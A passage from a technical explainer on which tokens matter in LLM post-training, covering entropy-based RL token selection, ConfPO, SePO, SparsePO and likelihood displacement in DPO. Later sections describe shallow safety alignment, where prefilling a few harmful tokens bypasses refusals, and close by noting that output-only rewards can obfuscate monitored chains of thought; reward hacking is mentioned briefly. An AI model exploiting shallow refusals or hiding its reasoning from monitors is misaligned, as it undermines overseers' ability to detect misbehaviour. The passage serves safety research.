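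*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured the entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. Just over half were below 0.01, which means the model gave one token a probability of about 99.9% or more. Only 20% were above 0.672. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.693, when both are equally likely, so it exceeds 0.672 only if the likelier token has a probability of no more than about 60%. The halving step, where a mistake removes most of the chance of success, would fall just below that cut-off, while the first word, which makes no difference, would be well above it.

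The match looks better in real solutions than in this example. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of thought. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens "forks".

They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. Lowering the temperature only at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense. Some of this would happen even if the forks had no special role, because sharpening a 99.9% probability changes almost nothing and flattening thousands of near-certain choices is bound to introduce errors. The harm from sharpening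 the probabilities at the forks is more informative, since it suggests that the model benefits from keeping several options open there.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The training experiment adds a single factor to the objective of DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Meng and colleagues also studied:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\;\min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

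Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer in a group, $|o_i|$ is its length and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and the clip limits how far one batch can move that ratio. The new factor, $\mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]$, is 1 when the token's entropy is at least the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The software resets $\tau$ for each batch so that 20% of the tokens meet the threshold.

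The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. They tested each on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Tokens per answer, all tokens | Tokens per answer, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59% | 70.69% | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40% | 64.39% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
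| Qwen3-8B | 53.71% | 54.23% | 4,022 | 5,508 |

Discarding 80% of the tokens did not hurt performance and apparently helped the larger models. About three-quarters of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain came from AIME 2024 and 2025, which have only 30 problems each. Its score rose from 45.6% to 56.7% on AIME 2025 but only from 94.4% to 94.9% on MATH500, where it had little room to improve.

The comparison is harder to interpret because models trained on the high-entropy tokens wrote 24% to 61% more, and a longer answer gives a model more room to check its work and try another approach. When the researchers raised the length limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training the largest model, its AIME 2024 score rose again, from 63.5% to 68.1%. Selecting tokens may therefore have helped mainly by lengthening the models' reasoning. The experiments don't include a comparison at equal length, which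 would settle this.

Training on only the other 80% of tokens made Qwen3-8B much worse. Small gradients explain part of this result, so it doesn't prove that those tokens contain no decisions. A token's update is proportional to the gradient of its log-probability. With respect to the score that the model computes for that token before converting scores to probabilities, this gradient is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It is 0.39 for a token with a probability of 61% and 0.001 for one with 99.9%. Including the near-certain half of the text in training therefore hardly changes the model.

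The researchers attribute the accuracy gain from dropping tokens to exploration, meaning that the model keeps trying different approaches during training. Its overall entropy stayed higher when it trained on 20% of the tokens than on 10%, 50% or all of them. The exact share mattered little for accuracy. The smallest model did about equally well with 10%, 20% and 50%, and the larger ones were only slightly less accurate at 10%.

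Two other results help show how general the effect is. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on high-entropy tokens also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although it was trained on math problems. The method also did better with Llama-3.1-8B, but that base model solved only about 1% of the training problems and first needed SFT on 10,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. Even then, its AIME scores were so low that the researchers call this result less convincing.

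The forks also stayed mostly in the same places. In text written by the trained 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the positions in its top fifth for entropy were also in the base model's top fifth. A list of high-entropy positions would therefore go out of date slowly, which is reassuring given Kakade and Langford's warning about measuring importance with an old model. The overlap also means that training left the model about as uncertain at most of these forks as before, so training can't have worked by removing that uncertainty.

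### Reruns by other teams

Several teams have since used high-entropy training as a baseline for their own methods, which gives a less partial test of it. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two models, each trained with one update per batch of answers and with eight. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a control, and *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three smaller models. The scores below are average accuracies on mathematics tests. The teams used different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

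| Rerun | Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, one update per batch | Qwen3-14B | 57.43 | 57.51 |
| Huang and colleagues, one update per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.56 | 50.73 |
| Huang and colleagues, eight updates per batch | Qwen3-14B | 56.16 | 55.88 |
| Huang and colleagues, eight updates per batch | Qwen2.5-32B | 51.48 | 51.49 |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 34.39 | 34.35 |
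| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 |

Only one of the eight reruns gained more than a point, so the large improvements mostly did not replicate. Training on only high-entropy tokens still usually worked about as well as training on all tokens, which is notable given how much text the method leaves out.

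The all-token runs in the two rows with eight updates per batch used the same wide clip as DAPO. High-entropy training beat ordinary GRPO with a narrower clip by 4.8 and 4.2 points. But widening the clip alone gained 5.0 and 4.2 points, so selecting tokens added no measurable benefit.

The length limits may explain why the reruns fell short of the original results. Huang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, and Lv and colleagues allowed 4,096. In the original experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME answers averaged about 12,000 tokens after high-entropy training, so a lower limit would have cut many of them off. In Lv's runs, the method didn't lengthen answers at all. If the original gains came largely from longer reasoning, the lower limits would have weakened the results, though the teams also differed in models, data and tests.

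### Random tokens as a control

Matching full training with a selected fifth of the tokens is less impressive if a random fifth works about as well. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a model on a random 20% of tokens, and it reached an average accuracy of 42.60, against 43.55 with every token. They describe this as recovering 97.8% of full performance, but that figure overstates the benefit of the training because it includes accuracy the model already had. If the model had scored 30 before training, for example, the random tokens would still have recovered 93% of the improvement.

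All the tokens of an answer have the same advantage, and the full update is an average over their contributions, so an average over a random fifth of them is noisier but points in the same direction over many batches. When the researchers compared the updates directly, the update from random tokens matched the full update more closely than the update from either of the structured subsets they examined.

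A rule for choosing tokens therefore has to beat random choice before its success is evidence about decisions. In a second set of runs, Li, Wu and colleagues measured average scores of 34.35 for high-entropy tokens and 33.70 for random ones, which is no clear difference given spreads of 1.14 and 0.71 across repeated runs. The comparison also varied widely between tests. Updating only high-entropy tokens gave 74.4 on MATH, against 70.9 for random tokens and 71.8 for all tokens, but only 1.8 on AIME, against 8.1 and 5.8.

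*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for selecting text tokens by entropy. On AIME 2024, training on the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy beat training on all of them and clearly beat training on random subsets of the same size. The evidence on written mathematics is therefore split, since selecting by entropy helped in one direct comparison and made almost no difference in another.

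Li, Wu and colleagues mainly studied a different measure, attention entropy. A language model gives each earlier token a weight when it computes the next one, and attention entropy measures how widely those weights are spread. Its correlation with token entropy is weak (−0.19). Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but reached only 31.72. Training on the highest 20% collapsed in five of eight runs, but the other three averaged 12.3 on AIME, about twice the score from training on all tokens.

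Selecting only the survivors overstates how good those tokens are, but the result led the researchers to a gentler method. They kept every token, gave more weight to those with low attention entropy early in training, and gradually shifted the weight toward those with high attention entropy. The average rose to between 37.15 and 37.40, depending on which layer of the model the measurements came from, compared with 34.39 for ordinary training. Useful tokens were evidently spread across the whole range of attention entropy, and the best ones to emphasize changed as the model learned.

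### Decisions the model is confident about

Selecting tokens by entropy can miss important ones when a problem includes an image. Suppose a geometry problem has a diagram and the model misreads a 40-degree angle as 50 degrees. The rest of the solution depends on that number, but the model may have written it with high confidence. High entropy tends to mark uncertainty about the next token, and a clear image often removes that uncertainty at the tokens that depend on it most.

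Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on about 4,200 problems. Its average score on seven visual tests was 57.11 when trained on all tokens, 56.54 when trained on the 20% with the highest entropy, and 56.50 when trained on the top 40%. Selecting tokens by entropy barely beat selecting them at random. To find out which tokens entropy selection missed, the researchers computed the token probabilities for each answer twice, once with the original image and once with noise added to it. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy included only 59% of the 20% whose probabilities changed most. A random 20% would include about 20% of them, so entropy is related to how much a token depends on the image, but selecting by entropy leaves out many image-dependent tokens.

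The paper's own method, VEPO, multiplies entropy by a score for how strongly the noise affects each token, and trains on the tokens where the product is highest. It raised the average to 58.82 but requires an extra pass through the model for every answer. The score combines two measurements of the noise's effect. Removing either one lowered the average by about 2.7 points, while removing entropy lowered it by only 0.9. For these problems, a token's dependence on the image mattered more than the model's uncertainty.

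### Rare tokens and surprising tokens

Models also make confident decisions in written mathematics. In the earlier table, the model computes 5 × 13 correctly 99% of the time, so the position has an entropy of 0.056. High-entropy training therefore never updates it, even when the model makes a mistake there that ruins the solution. The probability of the token the model wrote would reveal the mistake, because it was only 1%.

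Huang and colleagues compared token entropy and token probability on text from Qwen3-14B-Base. The 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were often formatting marks or routine terms such as "sqrt" and "times". The 1% with the lowest probability more often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* did find high entropy for "wait", but it used a finished reasoning model and ranked words by their average entropy. Which words look like forks apparently depends on the model and on how one counts them.

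The researchers worried about how GRPO treats these rare words. Suppose the model halves the equation wrongly, writes "Wait", checks its work and still misses the error. The answer is wrong, so "Wait" gets a negative advantage along with the rest of the response. If this happens often enough, the model stops writing "Wait" and loses its occasional chance to recover from 3w + 3 = 36.

Their remedy, Lp-Reg, updates every token but adds a penalty that keeps certain rare tokens from disappearing. The penalty applies only in answers with a negative advantage, to tokens in the lowest 1% of the batch by probability (0.5% for the larger model). The token must also have had more than 2% of the probability of the most likely alternative, and training collapsed without this threshold. If the top choice had 90%, for example, a "Wait" at 3% would be protected, while a stray word at 1% would count as noise.

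With one update per batch, Lp-Reg reached 60.17 on Qwen3-14B, against 57.43 for GRPO and 57.51 for high-entropy training. In the most useful control, applying the same penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy brought no improvement, so in this experiment low probability was a better criterion for choosing tokens than high entropy. Lp-Reg's lead was less consistent on Qwen2.5-32B, where it won with one update per batch but fell slightly behind high-entropy training with eight. All these figures are each run's best score during training, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate.

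Lv and colleagues combine the two measures in the Relative Surprisal Index:

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{H_t}$$

The numerator is the log-probability of the token the model wrote, given the question and the text so far. An RSI of 0 means the token was exactly as surprising as a typical one at that position. Values near 1 indicate a predictable token, and very negative values indicate one the model almost never writes there. The method trains only on tokens whose RSI falls within an interval. The lower limit was −6, and the upper limit was 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the size of the model.

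At the halving step, writing 18 has an RSI of 0.26 and writing 36 has an RSI of −0.41, so the method keeps both. The first word of the solution, with four equally likely options, always has an RSI of 0, in the middle of the interval. The error in multiplying 5 × 13 has an RSI of about −81, so the method discards it. RSI therefore fixes neither of the problems with entropy in this example, because it keeps the unimportant choice of first word and discards an important multiplication error.

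It did, however, improve accuracy over GRPO by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points for the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and answers were shorter in every case. Removing the lower limit erased the whole gain for the 3-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the benefit comes largely from stabilizing training, by keeping a few extremely surprising tokens from dominating the update, rather than from finding decisions. Fixed probability ranges, such as 10% to 90%, did worse than GRPO.

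The size of the gain is less certain. Lv and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed and, for each model, reported the best of three intervals on the same tests. Using any one interval for all three models would have gained only about 1.2 or 1.3 points on average.

Another limitation of entropy is that very different choices can have the same value. An even choice between "18" and "36" has an entropy of 0.693, and so does an even choice between "Call" and "Let". *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the full set of probabilities at each position with the average over the whole answer, and trains on the 10% of positions that differ most. Across seven tests and three Qwen2.5 models, this raised the chance that at least one of four attempts was right by an average of 4.37% over GRPO and 4.98% over high-entropy training. The second margin is larger, so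 high-entropy training must have done slightly worse than GRPO here as well.

This rule may not find decisions either. A position where the model is certain to write an unusual symbol also differs sharply from the average, although there is nothing to decide. The method can distinguish the pair 18 and 36 from the pair "Call" and "Let" only if one pair is rarer in the rest of the answer. None of these measures uses information about what happens after the token, which the rollouts in pivotal token search provide.

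### ConfPO

The same idea applies to preference pairs, where a trainer could restrict the loss to the tokens that matter in each answer. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects these tokens using the model's own probabilities.

They start from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, which stops long answers from getting low scores just for being long, and asks the preferred answer to lead by at least a margin $\gamma$. ConfPO takes the average over selected tokens only:

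$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|S_w|}\sum_{i\in S_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i})-\frac{\beta}{|S_l|}\sum_{i\in S_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i})-\gamma\right)\right]$$

$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sets of selected tokens in the preferred and rejected answers. A token is selected if its probability, given the prompt and the preceding text, is no higher than the mean probability of all tokens in the same answer. If an answer has five tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.40, 0.98 and 0.60, the mean is 0.784, and the method selects the third and fifth. The method repeats this comparison throughout training, so the sets change as the model changes.

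This requires no second model or extra pass, because SimPO already computes these probabilities for its loss. The only additional work is averaging them and comparing each token's probability with the mean.

The argument for choosing improbable tokens is that their gradients tend to be large, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. Yoon and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that a small share of tokens, mainly improbable ones, had most of the large gradients. Measuring every gradient directly would require a separate backward pass for each token, so probability serves as a substitute that takes less compute.

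A token with a large gradient changes the model, but not necessarily for the better. The researchers therefore trained on the improbable tokens alone and, separately, on the probable tokens alone. In both cases the model learned to rank the training pairs correctly. Judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary SimPO when it was trained on the improbable tokens, but training on the probable tokens either didn't improve the answers or made them worse.

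For the main tests, a GPT-4 model compared each answer with a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions. Each cell gives the SimPO score, then the ConfPO score.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
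|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 13.8 → 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 21.0 → 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 | 21.1 → 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 | 32.6 → 32.8 |

ConfPO does better in every comparison, but its length-controlled gains are only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the standard deviation of a win rate is about 1.6. The one large gain, 7.0 points for the Llama base model, came with answers that were 52% longer, and correcting for length reduces it to 1.3 points. As with high-entropy training, selecting tokens seems to have made at least one model more verbose. Tuning may also account for some of the difference, because ConfPO used the best of 18 combinations of settings, while SimPO used the settings from its original paper.

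The random control is stronger evidence that the choice of tokens matters in ConfPO. When the same number of tokens was chosen at random, the length-controlled win rate was 23.3 for the Mistral base model and 24.0 for the Llama one, three to four points below ordinary SimPO. ConfPO beat random choice by 5.6 and 4.3 points. Random tokens did much better in reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model keeps writing new answers and gets many chances to learn from similar tokens. ConfPO trains on each pair only once, so the model never learns from the tokens that random choice skips.

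The exact threshold matters less. A fixed cut-off of 0.6 and a geometric mean both did slightly better than SimPO and slightly worse than the ordinary mean. Yoon and colleagues also applied the rule to DPO, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1 to 23.3 for Mistral and from 25.4 to 29.4 for Llama. These gains are larger, but another team had trained and published the DPO models used for comparison.

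ConfPO is only loosely sparse. It selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end, spread evenly through the answers, so nearly every sentence would contain some. It would select both the first word of the rectangle solution and the slip in 5 × 13. Entropy would also select the first word but would miss the slip, because it measures the uncertainty at a position, not the probability of the token written there. However, the base models learned from answers that other models had written, so a low probability may only reflect an unfamiliar style.

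### Over-optimization

As preference training moves a model away from its starting point, the model's answers can first improve and then get worse, even while its score on the training objective keeps improving. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking, and they usually plot answer quality against the KL divergence from the starting model.

Yoon and colleagues trained many versions of both base models with different settings and plotted them this way. At a given distance from the starting model, the ConfPO versions generally had higher win rates than the SimPO ones, and the decline was milder. Their explanation is that changing tokens unrelated to the preference moves the model away from its starting point without improving the answers. For example, if a preferred solution happens to contain "Call the width w" and the rejected one contains "Let the width be w", learning to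 favor "Call" adds distance with no benefit.

That is plausible, but ConfPO's rule doesn't exclude such tokens, since "Call" at 25% is well below a typical mean. The rule mostly excludes text that the model would have written anyway. The plots show that the method makes better use of a given amount of change, but not which skipped tokens were responsible, and the researchers say that the effect still needs a theoretical explanation.

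### A small model that scores the tokens

A token's probability doesn't measure whether people liked it. SePO, the method introduced in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gets closer to measuring this by first training a separate, smaller model on the preferences.

1. Take a random sample of the preference pairs and train a small model on the preferred answers with SFT. This is the reference model.
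2. Train a copy of it on the same pairs with DPO. This is the oracle.
3. Score every token in the full dataset by $\log\pi_{\text{oracle}}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is positive if DPO made the token more likely.
4. Keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred answer and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one.
5. Train the large model on those tokens, with a loss like SimPO's.

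The score has a better theoretical basis than probability or entropy. For an ideally trained oracle $\pi^*$, the derivation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in value that it causes. This is the advantage from earlier in a slightly different form, with values that describe the ideal model and include the KL penalty. In principle, then, the score measures how much a token matters and in which direction.

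A real oracle has only verdicts on whole answers to work from, and many ways of dividing the credit among tokens would fit the same verdicts. If the preferred answers in the sample often begin with "Sure", that word will get a high score whether or not anyone cared about it. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens, and those rewards were only moderately concentrated. In preferred answers to general instructions, the top 36% of tokens accounted for 80% of the reward, while in question answering it took about half of the tokens to reach 80%.

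On three benchmarks, SePO beat methods that train on every token, and it worked with oracles up to 16.8 times smaller than the model they guided. A small model can apparently identify useful tokens in answers it could not have written. SePO could also select useful tokens from data of lower quality than the large model's own answers, while training on every token of that data led to over-optimization. The conference version by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reports that GPU training time fell by up to 60%.

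However, a trainer has to run SFT and DPO on the oracle and then score the whole dataset. SePO also chooses its tokens once, before the large model starts training, whereas ConfPO keeps revising its choice. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) removes the oracle and scores tokens by the difference in log-probability between the model being trained and a reference model. If the reference were an exact copy of the starting model, every score would be zero at first, so the method needs a different reference. Stronger reference models gave more reliable scores, but using them brings back some of the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

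### Learned masks

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) learns during training how much each token should count. Its loss has one term that rewards the model for favoring the preferred answer and another that involves the model's distance from the reference model at each token. A mask gives every token a weight in each term, and the two terms can share a mask or have separate ones. The model is free to move away from the reference model at tokens with zero weight in the distance term.

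A small set of additional parameters computes the mask by mapping the reference model's internal activations at each token to a number. A final function replaces negative numbers with zero, which drops those tokens. The developers train these parameters together with the language model, so there is no separate oracle, and discard the parameters afterwards. A simpler variant, MaPO, derives the weights directly from the activations instead of learning them.

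The sparsity of the masks depended on the task. When the researchers trained a model to write positive film reviews, the reward mask at first left out about 80% of the tokens and concentrated on phrases such as "watch it again". It included more tokens as training went on, and under some settings left out only 20% by the end. In programming, the masks kept most tokens from the start. This makes sense because a few words can make a review positive, while a program needs nearly every symbol to be right in order to run.

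SparsePO's results were also mixed. On film reviews, it let the model move further from the reference model with little or no loss of reward. On a set of reasoning and instruction tests, a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model averaged 7.22 after SFT alone, 5.74 after DPO, and 6.65 after SparsePO with a shared mask, so the mask reduced the drop from preference training but did not prevent it. In summarization, SparsePO balanced relevance and variety better but scored lower on a measure of faithfulness to the source.

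On the programming benchmark HumanEval, DPO did better than the shared mask, solving 46.3% of problems within 100 attempts against 42.7%. On MBPP, whose problems resemble the training data, the shared mask solved more problems than DPO within 100 attempts (64.8% against 62.4%) but slightly fewer with one attempt.

Because the same loss trains both the mask and the model, a learned mask can lower the loss by emphasizing whatever already separates the two answers, even if it has no connection with why someone preferred one of them. The fixed rules don't have this weakness. Christopoulou and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they first tried separate mask parameters for preferred and rejected answers. The model overfitted, and they went back to a single set for both.

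## What happens to steps that receive no feedback

A step can change a lot in training even if no judge looks at it. The model uses the same parameters for every step, so a preference pair at step three of the rectangle solution also affects how the model writes the other five. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this effect with a single DPO update on one pair of answers. The preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the likelihood of unrelated answers barely changed. Paraphrases of the preferred answer, which were not in the pair, also became more likely.

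Sparse feedback relies on training at one step to affect similar steps too. If training on "3w + 3 = 18" had no effect on "halving both sides leaves 3w + 3 = 18", the trainer would need a separate preference pair for every wording.

Later steps also change because they follow different text. The model halves the equation correctly about 61% of the time, and its chance of success after step two is 0.62. If training raised the rate of correct halving to 90% and changed nothing else, the chance of success would rise to about 0.87. Most solutions would then reach a width of 5, although the model would be no better at solving either equation. These effects are welcome, but the shared parameters also cause several unwanted ones.

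### When the preferred step becomes less likely

DPO can make the preferred text less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Suppose the model writes "3w + 3 = 18" 50% of the time, "3w + 3 = 36" 40% of the time, and something else the other 10%. The table compares two possible results of training on this pair with β = 0.5.

| | 3w + 3 = 18 | 3w + 3 = 36 | Anything else | DPO loss |
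|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0.34 |
| Displacement | 30% | 4% | 66% | 0.34 |

In the intended result, the preferred step becomes 1.5 times as likely and the rejected step a quarter as likely. With displacement, their probabilities are multiplied by 0.6 and 0.1. The ratio of the preferred step's probability to the rejected step's rises sixfold in both cases, so the loss is the same, $-\log\sigma(0.5\log 6)$, or 0.34.

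This shows that the loss permits displacement, but not why training would produce it. Razin and colleagues trace the cause to how a model represents text. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of this list with the token's own list. Suppose that each list has only two numbers, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, (−1, 1). The score of "No" then changes by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains most, because the difference between two negative words points away from negativity. (The tokens' own lists also change in training, which helps "No".)

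Razin and colleagues observed this in OLMo-1B, a small open model, when they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

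The two versions of step three resemble these one-word pairs. They differ only in the final number, so the model is in effect learning to prefer "18" to "36". Pal and colleagues, who introduced the Smaug models in 2024, had suggested that pairs with few differences in wording cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking pairs of chat answers by similarity and training on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. Similarity in wording did not predict displacement. A measure based on hidden embeddings, the CHES score, ranked the groups perfectly:

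$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the data, so a trainer could check step-level pairs before using them. But ordinary chat answers rarely differ by only a single number, so the test doesn't rule out a special risk for nearly identical steps. CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO degenerate on lightly edited answers.

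The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe request twice and trained it to prefer refusals, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs for the models they tested, both answers were already refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another.

### Adding a supervised term

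The usual remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred text likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the halving step counts as one token, the combined loss in the earlier example starts at 1.39. It falls to 0.63 with the intended result but rises to 1.55 with displacement, so training no longer has a reason to move that way. The term also keeps working late in training. As *3D-Properties* (2024) shows, once the rejected text has almost no probability, the DPO part stops pushing the preferred text up, while the supervised part continues.

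Pang and colleagues tested the supervised term on whole solutions to grade-school word problems, pairing right answers with wrong ones. Llama-2-70B-Chat began at 55.6% accuracy on GSM8K. One round of ordinary DPO raised this to 61.8%, while training on the same pairs with the term added raised it to 73.1%. The preferred solutions became less likely under ordinary DPO and more likely with the term.

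Running SFT first did not solve the problem. DPO reached only 60.3% accuracy when it started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred solutions, and the probability of those solutions fell by even more. *From r to Q* (2024) explains why some loss is unavoidable from this starting point. A model that perfectly fits the preferred answers already gives them the highest possible average log-probability, so any change must lower it. A fall in probability after SFT therefore does not by itself prove harm, although accuracy also suffered in this experiment. With the supervised term, accuracy was 73.1% with or without the earlier SFT, which is relevant to whether a developer can merge the two stages.

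Later tests support the supervised term, but other remedies have done better. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but Razin and colleagues raised them further by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back, so this approach discards at least 85% of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which keeps the difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum. MixDPO beat both DPO with a supervised term and the modified loss from the Smaug work on chat preferences with Llama-3-8B. Displacement is still an active problem, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it critical.

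For step-level pairs, feedback stays sparse if the supervised term covers only the corrected step three. If the term covers the whole corrected solution, the model also learns to imitate every other line, including any that were right by luck. Pang and colleagues compared the two losses only on whole solutions, so the benefit for single steps is an extrapolation.

### Safety training that changes only the opening

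Safety training usually trains models on complete refusals, yet it can mostly affect the first few tokens of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions on harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed much more at the first few positions than at later ones.

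A small change at the start of an answer can be enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

The arithmetic is the same as for a decision point. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

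$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a complete harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. The model's own samples then almost never include the later steps of a harmful answer, so training on those samples rarely corrects them. If something leads the model past the opening, it continues much as it did before training.

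Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that gradients cause the opening of an answer to change most in both SFT and DPO. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already gives the next words a high probability, and likely tokens have small gradients. Their theorem assumes that the probability of each later token is close to 1. In their measurements, that probability rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 50%, where the theorem's bound no longer rules anything out. Their argument explains the pattern well, but it can't be used to calculate the size of the difference.

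Qi and colleagues addressed this by training the model on situations that ordinary data leaves out. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from the start. The other half, it was given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. When its answer began with five harmful tokens, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases before this training and 2.8% afterwards. Its win rate on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

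Lyu and colleagues extend this idea by training models to recover at any point in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order of preference training by using DPO in stages, and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0 with staged DPO, compared with 3.3 with ordinary DPO. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep safety training as an open challenge, and proposes starting in pretraining.

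The rectangle problem has the same gap. After training on step three alone, the model may halve correctly 90% of the time, but its chance of success after "3w + 3 = 36" could still be 0.10. Raising that chance to 0.50 would add only four percentage points to the success rate after step two. The same increase would matter much more on problems where the model still often goes wrong. A misplaced mark can accidentally produce pairs that teach the model to go back and fix an error, and such pairs are therefore worth including deliberately.

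### Reasoning that the reward does not cover

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before giving an answer. Developers often compute the reward from the answer alone, partly to keep the reasoning monitorable, meaning that a person or another model can read it to detect misbehavior. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) argues that judging only the output can still affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

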